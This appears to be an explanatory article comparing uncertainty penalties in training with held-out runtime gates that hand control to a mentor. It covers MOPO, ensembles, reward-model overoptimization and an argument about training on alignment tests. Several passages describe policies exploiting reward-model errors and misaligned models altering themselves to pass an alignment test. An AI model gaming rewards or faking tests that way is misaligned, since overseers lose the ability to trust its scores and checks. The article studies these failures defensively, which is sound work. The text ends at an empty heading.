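# Uncertainty as a training penalty and uncertainty as a runtime trigger for handing over control

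## What are the two ways of using an uncertainty score?

A learned agent is a program, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, that chooses its actions using a rule learned from data. Such agents tend to be dependable in situations that resemble their training data and much less dependable elsewhere. Engineers therefore often compute an uncertainty score alongside each decision. The score, written u(s,a) for a situation s and an action a, should be high where the agent's predictions are unreliable.

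Developers can use the same uncertainty score in two ways. They can subtract it from the agent's reward during training, which trains the agent to lower the score and so to avoid unfamiliar situations. Or they can leave it out of training, so that the agent isn't trained to lower it, and use it only after deployment to hand control to a person or another backup whenever the score is high.

### Policies, rewards and learned models

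The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines a policy as the rule that turns the agent's current state s into an action a. Each action earns a reward r(s,a), a number that measures how good the step was. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts as 0.86. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

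Trial and error on real equipment is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers often train a network, called a learned model, to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. They can then train the policy on the model's predictions.

Language-model developers use a reward model for a different reason. They have no formula for what people want, so they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward function r(x,y) to the choices. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the probability that people prefer the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first answer's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

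Both kinds of model are estimated from limited data and can be badly wrong. Xu and colleagues point to a leading reward model of the time that picked the better answer in 46.6% of pairs in a hard test set, where random guessing would have got 50%.

### Where the score comes from

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is noise that no amount of data removes. Someone about to toss an unfamiliar coin has both, since a few hundred practice tosses would reveal its bias but not predict the next toss. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. For example, ice on a road is random noise for a car without a thermometer but partly predictable for a car with one.

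The epistemic part of the score matters most for both uses. For hand-offs, Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge can help where the reward model lacks data, but cannot settle a comparison on which people disagree.

The most common way to get an uncertainty score is to train an ensemble, a group of networks, often five, that learn the same task from different random starting points. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the variance of the members' predictions at a given input estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of the noise levels they predict estimates the aleatoric part. Suppose five networks predict a robot's next position as 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0. The variance is 0.004. If they predict 6, 14, 9, 11 and 10, the average is still 10, but the variance is 6.8, so there is little reason to trust the average. The method fails when all members make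 the same mistake, because they still agree with one another and the score stays low. This is called a shared error, a term that also covers cases where a reward estimate and its uncertainty score are wrong together.

A method that takes less compute uses only one network and measures how far an input lies from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) constrains the network's layers so that very different inputs stay far apart in its internal representation. It then replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. Xu and colleagues use this method, with a score that starts at 1 and rises as a comparison moves away from the training set.

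Working systems often don't follow these definitions strictly. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) use the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicts, hoping to capture both kinds of uncertainty, but concede that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) drop ensembles because members can disagree for harmless reasons. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle clockwise and half counter-clockwise, different networks may learn different routes and disagree most where the routes split, even though the training data covers that point well. They instead use the policy's training loss on the action it has just proposed as the uncertainty score.

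### Subtracting the score from the reward

The first use replaces the reward in training with

r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

The subtracted term is the penalty, and λ is a positive number that sets how much reward each unit of uncertainty removes. Yu and colleagues developed the method for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed record of past experience and cannot try anything out. They fit an ensemble of models to the record and generate short simulated runs that start from recorded states. At each step they compute the predicted reward, subtract λ times the score, and pass the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

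Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty score of 4, and another has a predicted reward of 7 and a score of 0.5. At λ = 0.5, their penalised rewards are 8 and 6.75, so the first action is still preferred. At λ = 1, they are 6 and 6.5, so the second is preferred. If λ is too low, the policy pursues rewards that may be only errors in the model's predictions, and if it is too high, the policy never leaves the recorded behaviour, even where something better is within reach.

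A theorem supports this penalty. If u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ has the size the theory prescribes, then the penalized return is a lower bound on the return the policy would earn in the real environment. No score in practical use meets the first condition. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat λ as a setting for the user to tune, larger where u understates the error. Wherever the score is too low, a policy trained on the penalized reward can exploit the underestimate. The method is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to train controllers for real robots.

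### Handing over when the score is high

In the second use the policy trains on r alone. At deployment a gate compares the score with a threshold τ at each step:

- if u(s,a) ≤ τ, the agent carries out its own action;
- if u(s,a) > τ, control passes to the mentor.

The mentor is the person, stronger model or safe fallback controller that takes over. A held-out gate is a gate whose score played no part in training the policy. Robotics researchers call the same device a runtime monitor. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) defines it by a score computed from everything observed so far, a threshold, and a detection time, which is when the score first exceeds the threshold.

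Developers usually set τ as a percentile of the scores that the policy produces on familiar data. Lee and colleagues compute the score for every example in the training set and, in most of their tasks, put the threshold at the 99th percentile, so one training example in a hundred exceeds it. But a robot makes many decisions in one task. Over sixty independent decisions, a gate with a 1% error rate would fire at least once in about 45% of ordinary runs. In several tasks, Lee and colleagues therefore require two violations in a row, which would cut the figure to under 1% if successive scores were independent. The real reduction is smaller because successive scores are not independent.

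Other methods set the threshold τ using different data. *ReAP* (2026) uses successful runs held out from training, and lets the threshold vary over the course of a task, since even a good run has phases with higher scores. *HG-DAgger* (2018) learns τ from the moments when human supervisors chose to step in.

Some of these methods borrow from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees a chosen error rate on new cases. Gillis and Trappenberg note that its main condition is that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. This condition is awkward for a gate, whose purpose is to catch cases from other sources. Setting the threshold at a percentile of familiar scores controls how often the gate interrupts ordinary work, but not how often it fails to trigger in a dangerous situation.

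A miss occurs when the situation is unfamiliar and dangerous but the score stays low. A false alarm occurs when the score is high although the agent would have acted well. The hand-off rate is the share of time steps or tasks that go to the mentor.

Experiments rarely measure misses in this exact sense. As is common, *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) measures the share of failed runs in which its gate fires and the share of successful runs in which it does not. But a robot can also fail in thoroughly familiar conditions, and no uncertainty score should be expected to detect those failures.

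On this measure, the gate of Lee and colleagues caught 88% of failures in a simulated block-stacking task and raised false alarms in 23% of successful runs. The policy succeeded about half the time, so the gate called for help in roughly 55 of 100 runs, and most of those calls were justified. If these rates held as the policy improved, more of the mentor's time would go to false alarms. With a policy that succeeded 95% of the time, the gate would hand over control in about 26% of runs, and five in six of those hand-offs would be unnecessary.

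Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false alarms and the hand-off rate. Xu and colleagues show how the hand-off rate grows in a system where the agent hands over a judgement instead of the controls. Their reward model compares two answers and passes uncertain comparisons to a slower, stronger language model. With no hand-offs, its average accuracy on one benchmark was 87.3%. A threshold of 1.45 sent 1.9% of comparisons to the stronger model and raised accuracy to 88.0%. Lowering the threshold to 1.30 sent 42.5% and raised accuracy to 91.6%. Sending every comparison gave 92.3%.

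Whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed failures depends on the consequences of each. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when two different scores both exceed their thresholds, which avoids many false alarms and still predicts 91% of failures. Where a failure could injure someone, the paper suggests raising an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold.

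### Selection pressure

Suppose a firm tests two hundred typists and hires the one with the highest score. That score reflects skill, but also errors in the test, such as when an applicant gets an easy passage or has already practiced the same text. The more applicants the firm tests, the more these errors affect who gets hired. Suppose instead that the firm hires on references and then uses the test to decide who needs a supervisor. The test is no more accurate, but its errors no longer affect who gets hired.

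Selection pressure is the degree to which a process favours policies or actions because they score well on a given measure. Training on r − λu puts the uncertainty score under strong pressure. Each update moves the policy towards behaviour with a low score, whether the score is low because the behaviour is familiar or because the score is wrong. A held-out gate reduces this pressure by using the score only after training. Li and colleagues use a learned signal to decide when to call for help, instead of optimizing it directly, because policies that directly optimize an imperfect signal may exploit its inaccuracies. Some pressure can remain with a held-out gate, for example if developers retrain the policy whenever it hands over control too often. Another drawback is that nothing in r alone steers the policy towards situations it can handle.

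### A gate that also acts during training

Developers can also use the gate while the policy is still learning. Murphy describes how, in the MOReL method, a high uncertainty score during simulated practice sends the agent into a low-reward state it cannot leave. Yu and colleagues contrast this hard cut-off with MOPO's penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

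In robot learning, a runtime trigger can also affect training indirectly. Lee and colleagues let a robot attempt a task and give control to an expert when its uncertainty score stays high. They then add the expert's actions to the training data and retrain. Li and colleagues do the same with a gate that triggers when progress on the task stalls or reverses. Neither system has an uncertainty term in its training objective, but the gate determines which situations the expert's corrections cover, and so changes what the policy learns. The gate can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticizes preset thresholds for this reason. Lee and colleagues recompute theirs after every round of training.

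Developers face the same choice of timing with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. They can add the filter at deployment or run it throughout training. The three arrangements for the uncertainty score compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What receives the score | When | What earns the policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The training algorithm, inside the reward | At every training step | Task reward minus λ times the score |
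| Held-out gate | The gate alone | At deployment only | Task reward |
| Training-time gate | The gate, whose hand-offs alter the training runs or data | During training, and usually at deployment too | Task reward with hand-offs in force, or agreement with the mentor's actions in imitation learning |

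## Why does training on a penalty lead a policy to the penalty's errors?

Some behaviours have a high penalized reward only because the learned model overestimates their reward while the uncertainty score stays low. The longer training runs, the more of these errors it finds.

### The MOPO algorithm

The details of MOPO, the offline method of Yu and colleagues, show where the pressure comes from:

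1. Train seven networks on the recorded experience. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and the reward. Keep the five networks that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Draw a state from the record, let the current policy choose an action, and draw the next state and the reward from one of the five networks, picked at random. Continue for a few steps, usually one or five.
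3. Subtract the penalty from each reward, with the largest predicted standard deviation as u.
4. Improve the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on batches in which 5% of the transitions come from the record and 95% from the simulated runs. Return to step 2.

The improved policy generates the next simulated runs. If the penalized reward is high in some part of the model, more and more of the simulated data will come from that part. Nothing in the loop checks the new runs against the real environment.

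### What the guarantee requires

Write η(π) for the return that a policy π earns in the real environment, and ε(π) for the total discounted uncertainty score that it collects in the learned model. The theorem states that MOPO's policy, π̂, satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π

π can be the policy that produced the record. The networks learned from that policy's data, so its ε should be small, and MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy.

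The proof is short. Suppose λu is always large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors. Then a policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most λε(π). Subtracting λε(π) from the return in the model gives the penalized return, η̃(π), which therefore never exceeds the real return. MOPO picks the policy with the highest penalized return, so

η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

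The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate π by λε(π), and the penalty then takes off the same amount again.

All of this depends on u never being smaller than the model's true error. Accuracy on average is not enough, because the first inequality in the chain concerns π̂, the policy that the optimization selects, and nobody knows beforehand where that policy will go. Even if u is large enough in 99.9% of cases, π̂ may still spend most of its time in the other 0.1%. The same condition appears in a more general theorem on pessimistic algorithms, which *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) applies to MOPO and its successors.

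Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes, and its model overestimates some of them.

| Route | Predicted return | Real return | Score u | Penalized, λ = 1 | Penalized, λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Icy path | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −72.5 |
| Stairs | 12.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

On the icy path the penalty works as intended. The prediction is 7 too high, but the score is 7.5, so the robot doesn't take that route. On the stairs the prediction is 10 too high, but the score is only 1. At λ = 1 the robot therefore takes the stairs and earns 2, less than it would have earned on its usual route.

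Raising λ only partly helps. The robot chooses the stairs at every λ below 10 and the usual route at every λ above it, but never the shortcut, which is really the best option. Without the stairs, it would have chosen the shortcut at λ = 1. A score that is too low in one place can therefore keep the robot from choosing its best option at any λ.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

A policy that searches through many options is likely to find a region that is scored inaccurately. Suppose two answers are equally good, and an evaluator's error on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average error is zero. But if a developer always picks the answer with the higher score, that answer has an error of −1 only when both errors are −1, which happens one time in four. Its average error is +0.5.

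Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how this effect grows with the number of candidates. Let each of K candidates have a score equal to its true quality plus an error z. The errors average zero, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number t,

exp(t · E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(t · max z)] ≤ sum of E[exp(t · z)] over all K ≤ K · exp(t²v/2)

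The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms, and the third is the assumption about large errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The chosen candidate's error can't be larger than the largest error among the candidates, so its score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average.

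With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for ten candidates, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest error averages 1.5 for ten candidates and 3.2 for a thousand, which is not far below the bound.

A winner whose quality is overstated can still be a good choice. The same derivation shows that the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound, and the shortfall is usually much smaller. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of settings, with 50,000 prompts each, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

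A policy trained on a penalty is optimized for the penalized reward r − λu, so the error that matters is the error in that whole expression. If the model overestimates a reward by e, the penalized reward is too high by e − λu. A good uncertainty score makes this error smaller and less variable, but training still selects the behaviours where it is largest. Those are the penalty's errors, where e is large but u is small.

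Some behaviours receive too small a penalty by chance alone. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical relative error of about 71%. If the members' errors are independent and normal, the estimate will be less than a tenth of the true variance for about one response in 57, because the five values happened to fall close together. A search through a thousand responses would find more than a dozen of these. Some algorithms add further noise by estimating the penalty from randomly sampled next states. Akgül and colleagues found that in a toy example the estimate remained imprecise even after 10,000 samples. Developers then need a larger penalty to stay safe, which restricts the policy more than necessary.

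Training also differs from drawing K candidates and keeping the best because each update changes which candidates the policy produces next. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose later candidates, provided the errors still meet the same condition given everything the search has already found. They concede that this condition can fail during training. As updates move the policy into regions where the score is unreliable, v can grow, and v matters more than K because K enters the bound only through its logarithm.

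### Errors that ensemble members share

Shared errors make the problem worse when the score is disagreement within an ensemble. Let the error of member j be

e_j = c + w_j

where c is the shared error and w_j is the member's individual error. Assume that c and all the w_j are independent and average zero. In an ensemble of J members, averaging the predictions leaves c untouched and shrinks the individual part, so the variance of the mean's error is

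Var(c) + Var(w_j)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean. When we subtract the mean from each prediction, c cancels. The expected disagreement is therefore

(J − 1)/J · Var(w_j)

This formula doesn't include the shared error. In the following cases, each member is equally inaccurate, with a total error variance of 1.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(w_j) | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement, K = 1,000 |
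|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, individual errors only | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.66 |
| 5 members, mostly shared errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.41 |
| 50 members, mostly shared errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.33 |

The five ensemble members with individual errors disagree five times as much as the five with mostly shared errors, yet their mean is far more accurate. A penalty on disagreement would therefore penalize the more trustworthy ensemble more. Adding 45 members to the ensemble with mostly shared errors hardly changes anything.

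No calculation on the members' scores alone can recover c. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error. The scores don't change, so telling the two situations apart requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer. If that evidence comes from another imperfect judge, the judge's noise looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They therefore recommend using two references that work in different ways.

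*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case from language-model training in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy picked up the pattern and kept apologizing until training collapsed. If five reward models had learned the same pattern from the same preference data, they would have agreed on the high scores, and a penalty on disagreement would not have lowered them.

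Other exploits do increase disagreement among an ensemble's members, so a penalty on disagreement can discourage them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes policies that maximize an ensemble's average reward and quickly find responses that some members overrate but others do not.

In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four language-model judges shared so much of their error that they reduced the variance only as much as about one and a half independent judges would. In another, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. About 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the plain average of the judges' scores found a correct answer for 12 problems, and choosing by the average minus an uncertainty penalty found one for 13. The language model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so this test could easily have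 missed a moderate benefit from the penalty.

### Does the score still track error when a policy exploits the model?

Whether a penalty works depends on how well the uncertainty score u tracks the model's real error where training takes the policy. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) measured this for six uncertainty scores on two kinds of data, using two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper.

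For the "transfer" data, they trained the models on one set of recordings and tested them on recordings from other policies. For the "exploiting" data, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' runs from the model in the real simulator and measured how far each predicted next state was from the true one.

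Each cell below gives the rank correlation between score and error, followed by the linear correlation. A rank correlation of 1 means the score orders all cases correctly by error, and 0 means it doesn't help order them.

| Uncertainty score | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
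| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

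When the data come from exploiting policies, the four useful scores lose about 0.2 of rank correlation on HalfCheetah and almost nothing on Hopper. So exploitation sometimes makes a score less reliable, but a rank correlation of 0.6 is still quite informative.

These figures probably overstate the penalty's reliability, though. The exploiting policies were trained only on the predicted reward, so they had no tendency to seek out places where u was too low. A policy trained on r − λu does, so the correlation on its own data could be lower.

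Lu and colleagues also found that the better scores follow the model's error more closely than they follow distance from the recorded data. They can be low even far from that data, which lets the policy go there without a large penalty. This is useful where the model generalizes correctly but dangerous where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Training with no penalty, an estimated penalty and the true error

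A more direct test is to train the same algorithm with different penalties. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with a version that had no penalty and one that used the model's true prediction error as the penalty. They could compute that error because the "real" environment was also a simulator. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Task | No penalty | Estimated penalty | True-error penalty |
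|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, run | 6,409 ± 429 | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,984 ± 148 |
| Walker, walk | 1,421 ± 359 | 1,916 ± 611 | not available |
| HalfCheetah, jump | −981 ± 5,625 | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,819 ± 136 |
| Ant, run at an angle | 19 ± 49 | 2,531 ± 137 | not available |

In the last two tasks, the robot has to do something that isn't in the recorded data. The HalfCheetah data, for example, contain only running, but the policy has to learn to jump. The policy fails at these two tasks without the penalty and succeeds with it. In the running task, the penalty leaves the average result unchanged but makes the results much more consistent.

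The true-error penalty did 9% better than the estimated penalty in one task and slightly worse in the other. It should have done much better if policies had heavily exploited the estimated penalty's errors, so those errors did little damage in these tasks.

The conditions were favourable, however. Simulated runs lasted at most five steps in most tasks and 25 in the ant task, which gave the policy little chance to move far from the recorded data. In the jumping and angle tasks, the simulated runs used random actions instead of the policy's own, so the policy couldn't steer the data towards low uncertainty scores. For the standard benchmark tasks, Yu and colleagues chose λ by comparing final performance, which a developer who has only a fixed record cannot do. The method also did poorly when the ant had to turn by 60 degrees instead of 30. Its average return was 841, less than half that of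 the best run in the record.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) questioned why the penalty helps. They replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which removed all model errors and made every uncertainty penalty zero. MOPO and its relatives then failed completely in most environments, although a perfect model should have improved their performance.

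Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short simulated runs. Soft actor-critic keeps an estimate of the future return from each state and updates it using the estimate for the next state. Some states can appear only as the last state of a short run. The algorithm never corrects the estimates for these states, so they can be arbitrarily wrong, but it still uses them to update others. The policy then learns to reach the states with the most inflated estimates, and the inflation spreads to the estimates for other states.

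Estimates of future return exploded in the same way in unpenalized training with a learned model. Errors in the predicted reward could have explained this only if single rewards had reached about 100 million, but they stayed below 10. On these benchmarks, the penalty seems to have helped mainly by holding down the inflated estimates, which makes Yu and colleagues' comparison weaker evidence that u tracks the model's errors. The underlying problem is still the same, because the policy again picks out whatever the algorithm overestimates most.

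If inflated estimates are the main problem, there may be other ways to reduce their effect. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty and use much longer simulated runs, typically of 64 to 512 steps. The estimate at the end of a run counts for less as the run gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and under 1% after 512. They use the uncertainty score only to stop a simulated run when the score exceeds a threshold. Across 33 datasets, their method performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms, and it beat the best previous results on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets.

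They explain the last result with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays out half the time, and the record contains only pulls of that arm. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the other arm. With a large enough λ, the policy always pulls the familiar arm, even if the other one pays out nine times in ten. A policy trained without a penalty tries the unknown arm a few times and then settles on the better one. If the unknown arm is worse, this wastes a few pulls out of a hundred. The penalty does harm in this example even though the uncertainty score is correctly high.

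Pessimism is still competitive. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, reached state-of-the-art results without an explicit penalty term, by giving more weight to the models in an ensemble that predict the lowest returns. Their guarantee has a condition much like MOPO's. The method is certain to underestimate the real return only if the ensemble includes the true environment. They consider this easy to satisfy with enough data, but even a small chance that it fails greatly weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance that the true environment is missing, the permitted overestimate can reach about 19,600 times the largest single reward. No policy can earn more than 100 times that reward in total, so a bound that large is uninformative.

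### Penalties on uncertain reward models

Language-model developers meet the same problem with reward models. As training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the real quality of the answers eventually starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the reward model is reliable, so several groups have added a second penalty that does.

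In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble by attaching five small sets of trainable weights to one frozen language model. When trained in the ordinary way, the five members were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training, which made it hard to tell good answers from those of an over-trained policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the members' weights apart.

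They tested the ensemble on summarizing forum posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. When the policy trained on the ensemble's average reward, it overoptimized markedly, even with the more diverse ensemble. When they subtracted the ensemble's disagreement from that average, the larger model's ratings no longer declined, and they were higher than without the penalty. The ensemble's own reward was lower, as expected if the penalty kept the policy away from exaggerated scores.

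The experiment favours ensembles. The larger reward model also labelled the training data, so it was the correct standard by construction. The experiment therefore could not reveal the mistakes that human raters make consistently, which every ensemble member would learn. The policy was also small, at 1.3 billion parameters. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too cautious about good answers that differ slightly from the training data.

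In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the ensemble with PURM, a reward model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's reward. Its uncertainty score measures how much this distribution overlaps with those of other answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy and had a language model compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows the peak win rate and when it occurred.

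| Reward used in training | Training steps until the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble of five, average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, lowest member | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, average minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM with penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM with its penalty allowed 50% more training than the ordinary reward model before quality began to fall, and quality reached a higher peak. Subtracting the ensemble's variance from its average reward helped less, raising the peak by less than a point over the average alone without delaying it. Sun and colleagues also found that the ensemble's uncertainty was about the same for ordinary chat as for legal questions, mathematics and foreign languages, even though those last three didn't resemble its training data. One would expect this if the ensemble's members share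 most of their errors.

PURM's uncertainty score can miss exploits because it treats low overlap between reward distributions as certainty. Two distributions overlap less the further apart their means are. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal, 0.61 when they differ by 2, and 0.01 when they differ by 6. An answer with a reward far above all others therefore counts as very certain, although an absurdly high reward is a typical sign of an exploit. This problem lessens only as similar answers accumulate in the set that PURM uses for comparison. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the policy gained more from the penalty than it lost through this problem, at least for the first 960 steps.

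The choice of formula matters in ensembles too. Hahami and colleagues show that the average, the lowest score and the average minus variance are all special cases or approximations of one pessimistic reward. Suppose eight members of an ensemble give an answer 8 points and two give it 2. The average is 6.8 and the lowest score is 2. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the average minus variance is 0.4, which is lower than any member's score and hard to justify. Hahami and colleagues conclude that any such rule is useful only if the variance reflects real ignorance, and that this is less likely when reward models are trained in the usual way, which discards how strongly people preferred one answer.

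A penalty can use distance instead of disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal representation in the reward model is far from those of answers by the policy's starting model. This penalty can catch a shared error if the error occurs in unusual answers. An ordinary-looking answer with an extra apology might still escape the penalty.

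### How far a penalty helps

A penalty can remove only the errors its score detects. Once the policy has learned to avoid those, the behaviours with the highest penalized rewards are those whose errors the score misses, so further training moves the policy towards them. In the earlier example of five members with mostly shared errors, even a penalty that eliminated every individual error would lower the bound on overstatement only from 3.41 to 3.32.

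A larger λ doesn't overcome this limit. Sun and colleagues found that λ = 10 worked best, that λ = 0 did about as well as an ordinary reward model, and that λ = 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. Too much caution may also do harm later. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that policies trained more conservatively offline exploited the reward more when they continued to learn online.

Penalties have worked best where training is short, simulated runs stay close to real data and ensemble members make different mistakes. MOPO's jumping task met the first two conditions, and its penalty did as well as a penalty based on the true error. In language-model training, the members are often similar and training is long. In measurements there, the penalty makes quality peak later and higher, but quality still declines afterward. The penalized reward can keep rising after that peak, so developers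 need a measurement not used in training to know when to stop, such as human ratings, known correct answers or trials in the real environment.

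## How much weaker is the selection pressure on a gate that training never saw?

Penalizing uncertainty during training steers a policy towards errors in the uncertainty score. If the score is used only in a held-out gate, it is wrong just as often, but training doesn't steer the policy towards its errors. How much this helps depends on how many options the policy can search through and on whether people and programs use the score to make choices after training.

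### Training on a test or saving it for the end

Matt MacDermott made the argument in 2025 about whole AI models. Suppose developers have a list of training methods, and only 10% of the resulting models are aligned, meaning they pursue what the developers intended. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails is enough to make it pass.

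The developers could run the test only at the end of training. If a model fails, they discard it and train another with a method picked at random from the list. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developers need five or six training runs on average.

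Alternatively, they could penalize failing the test during training. The small change in weights then removes the penalty and leaves the model misaligned. Almost every model passes, but about 10% are aligned, as before. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott treats the 10% as likely, not certain, because nobody can be sure how an extra term in the objective alters training.

Keeping the test out of training helps less when the test is poor or aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. In the earlier example, passing a second, equally good test with independent errors would raise the chance that the model is aligned from 50% to 90%.

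One commenter objected that the original training objective has no special status. It may already correlate with the test, so even a test that developers never train on isn't fully independent of training, and sometimes they would do better to strengthen the correlation. A reply post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, works this out with odds:

odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

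In MacDermott's example this is 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test can change both factors. If it makes the test useless, the first factor falls from 9 to 1, and the share of aligned models must rise from 10% to 50% to keep the odds even. The post argues that this is possible if the penalty acts early, before the model can fake its answers and before its values settle. Developers who can afford only one run have another reason to train on the test, since they may have to use the model even if it fails.

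According to the post, training runs are also probably not independent. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if one model failed before it, and to 1.2% if two did. Developers who continue until a model passes end up with an aligned one 10% of the time, which is no better than without a test.

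### From whole models to single actions

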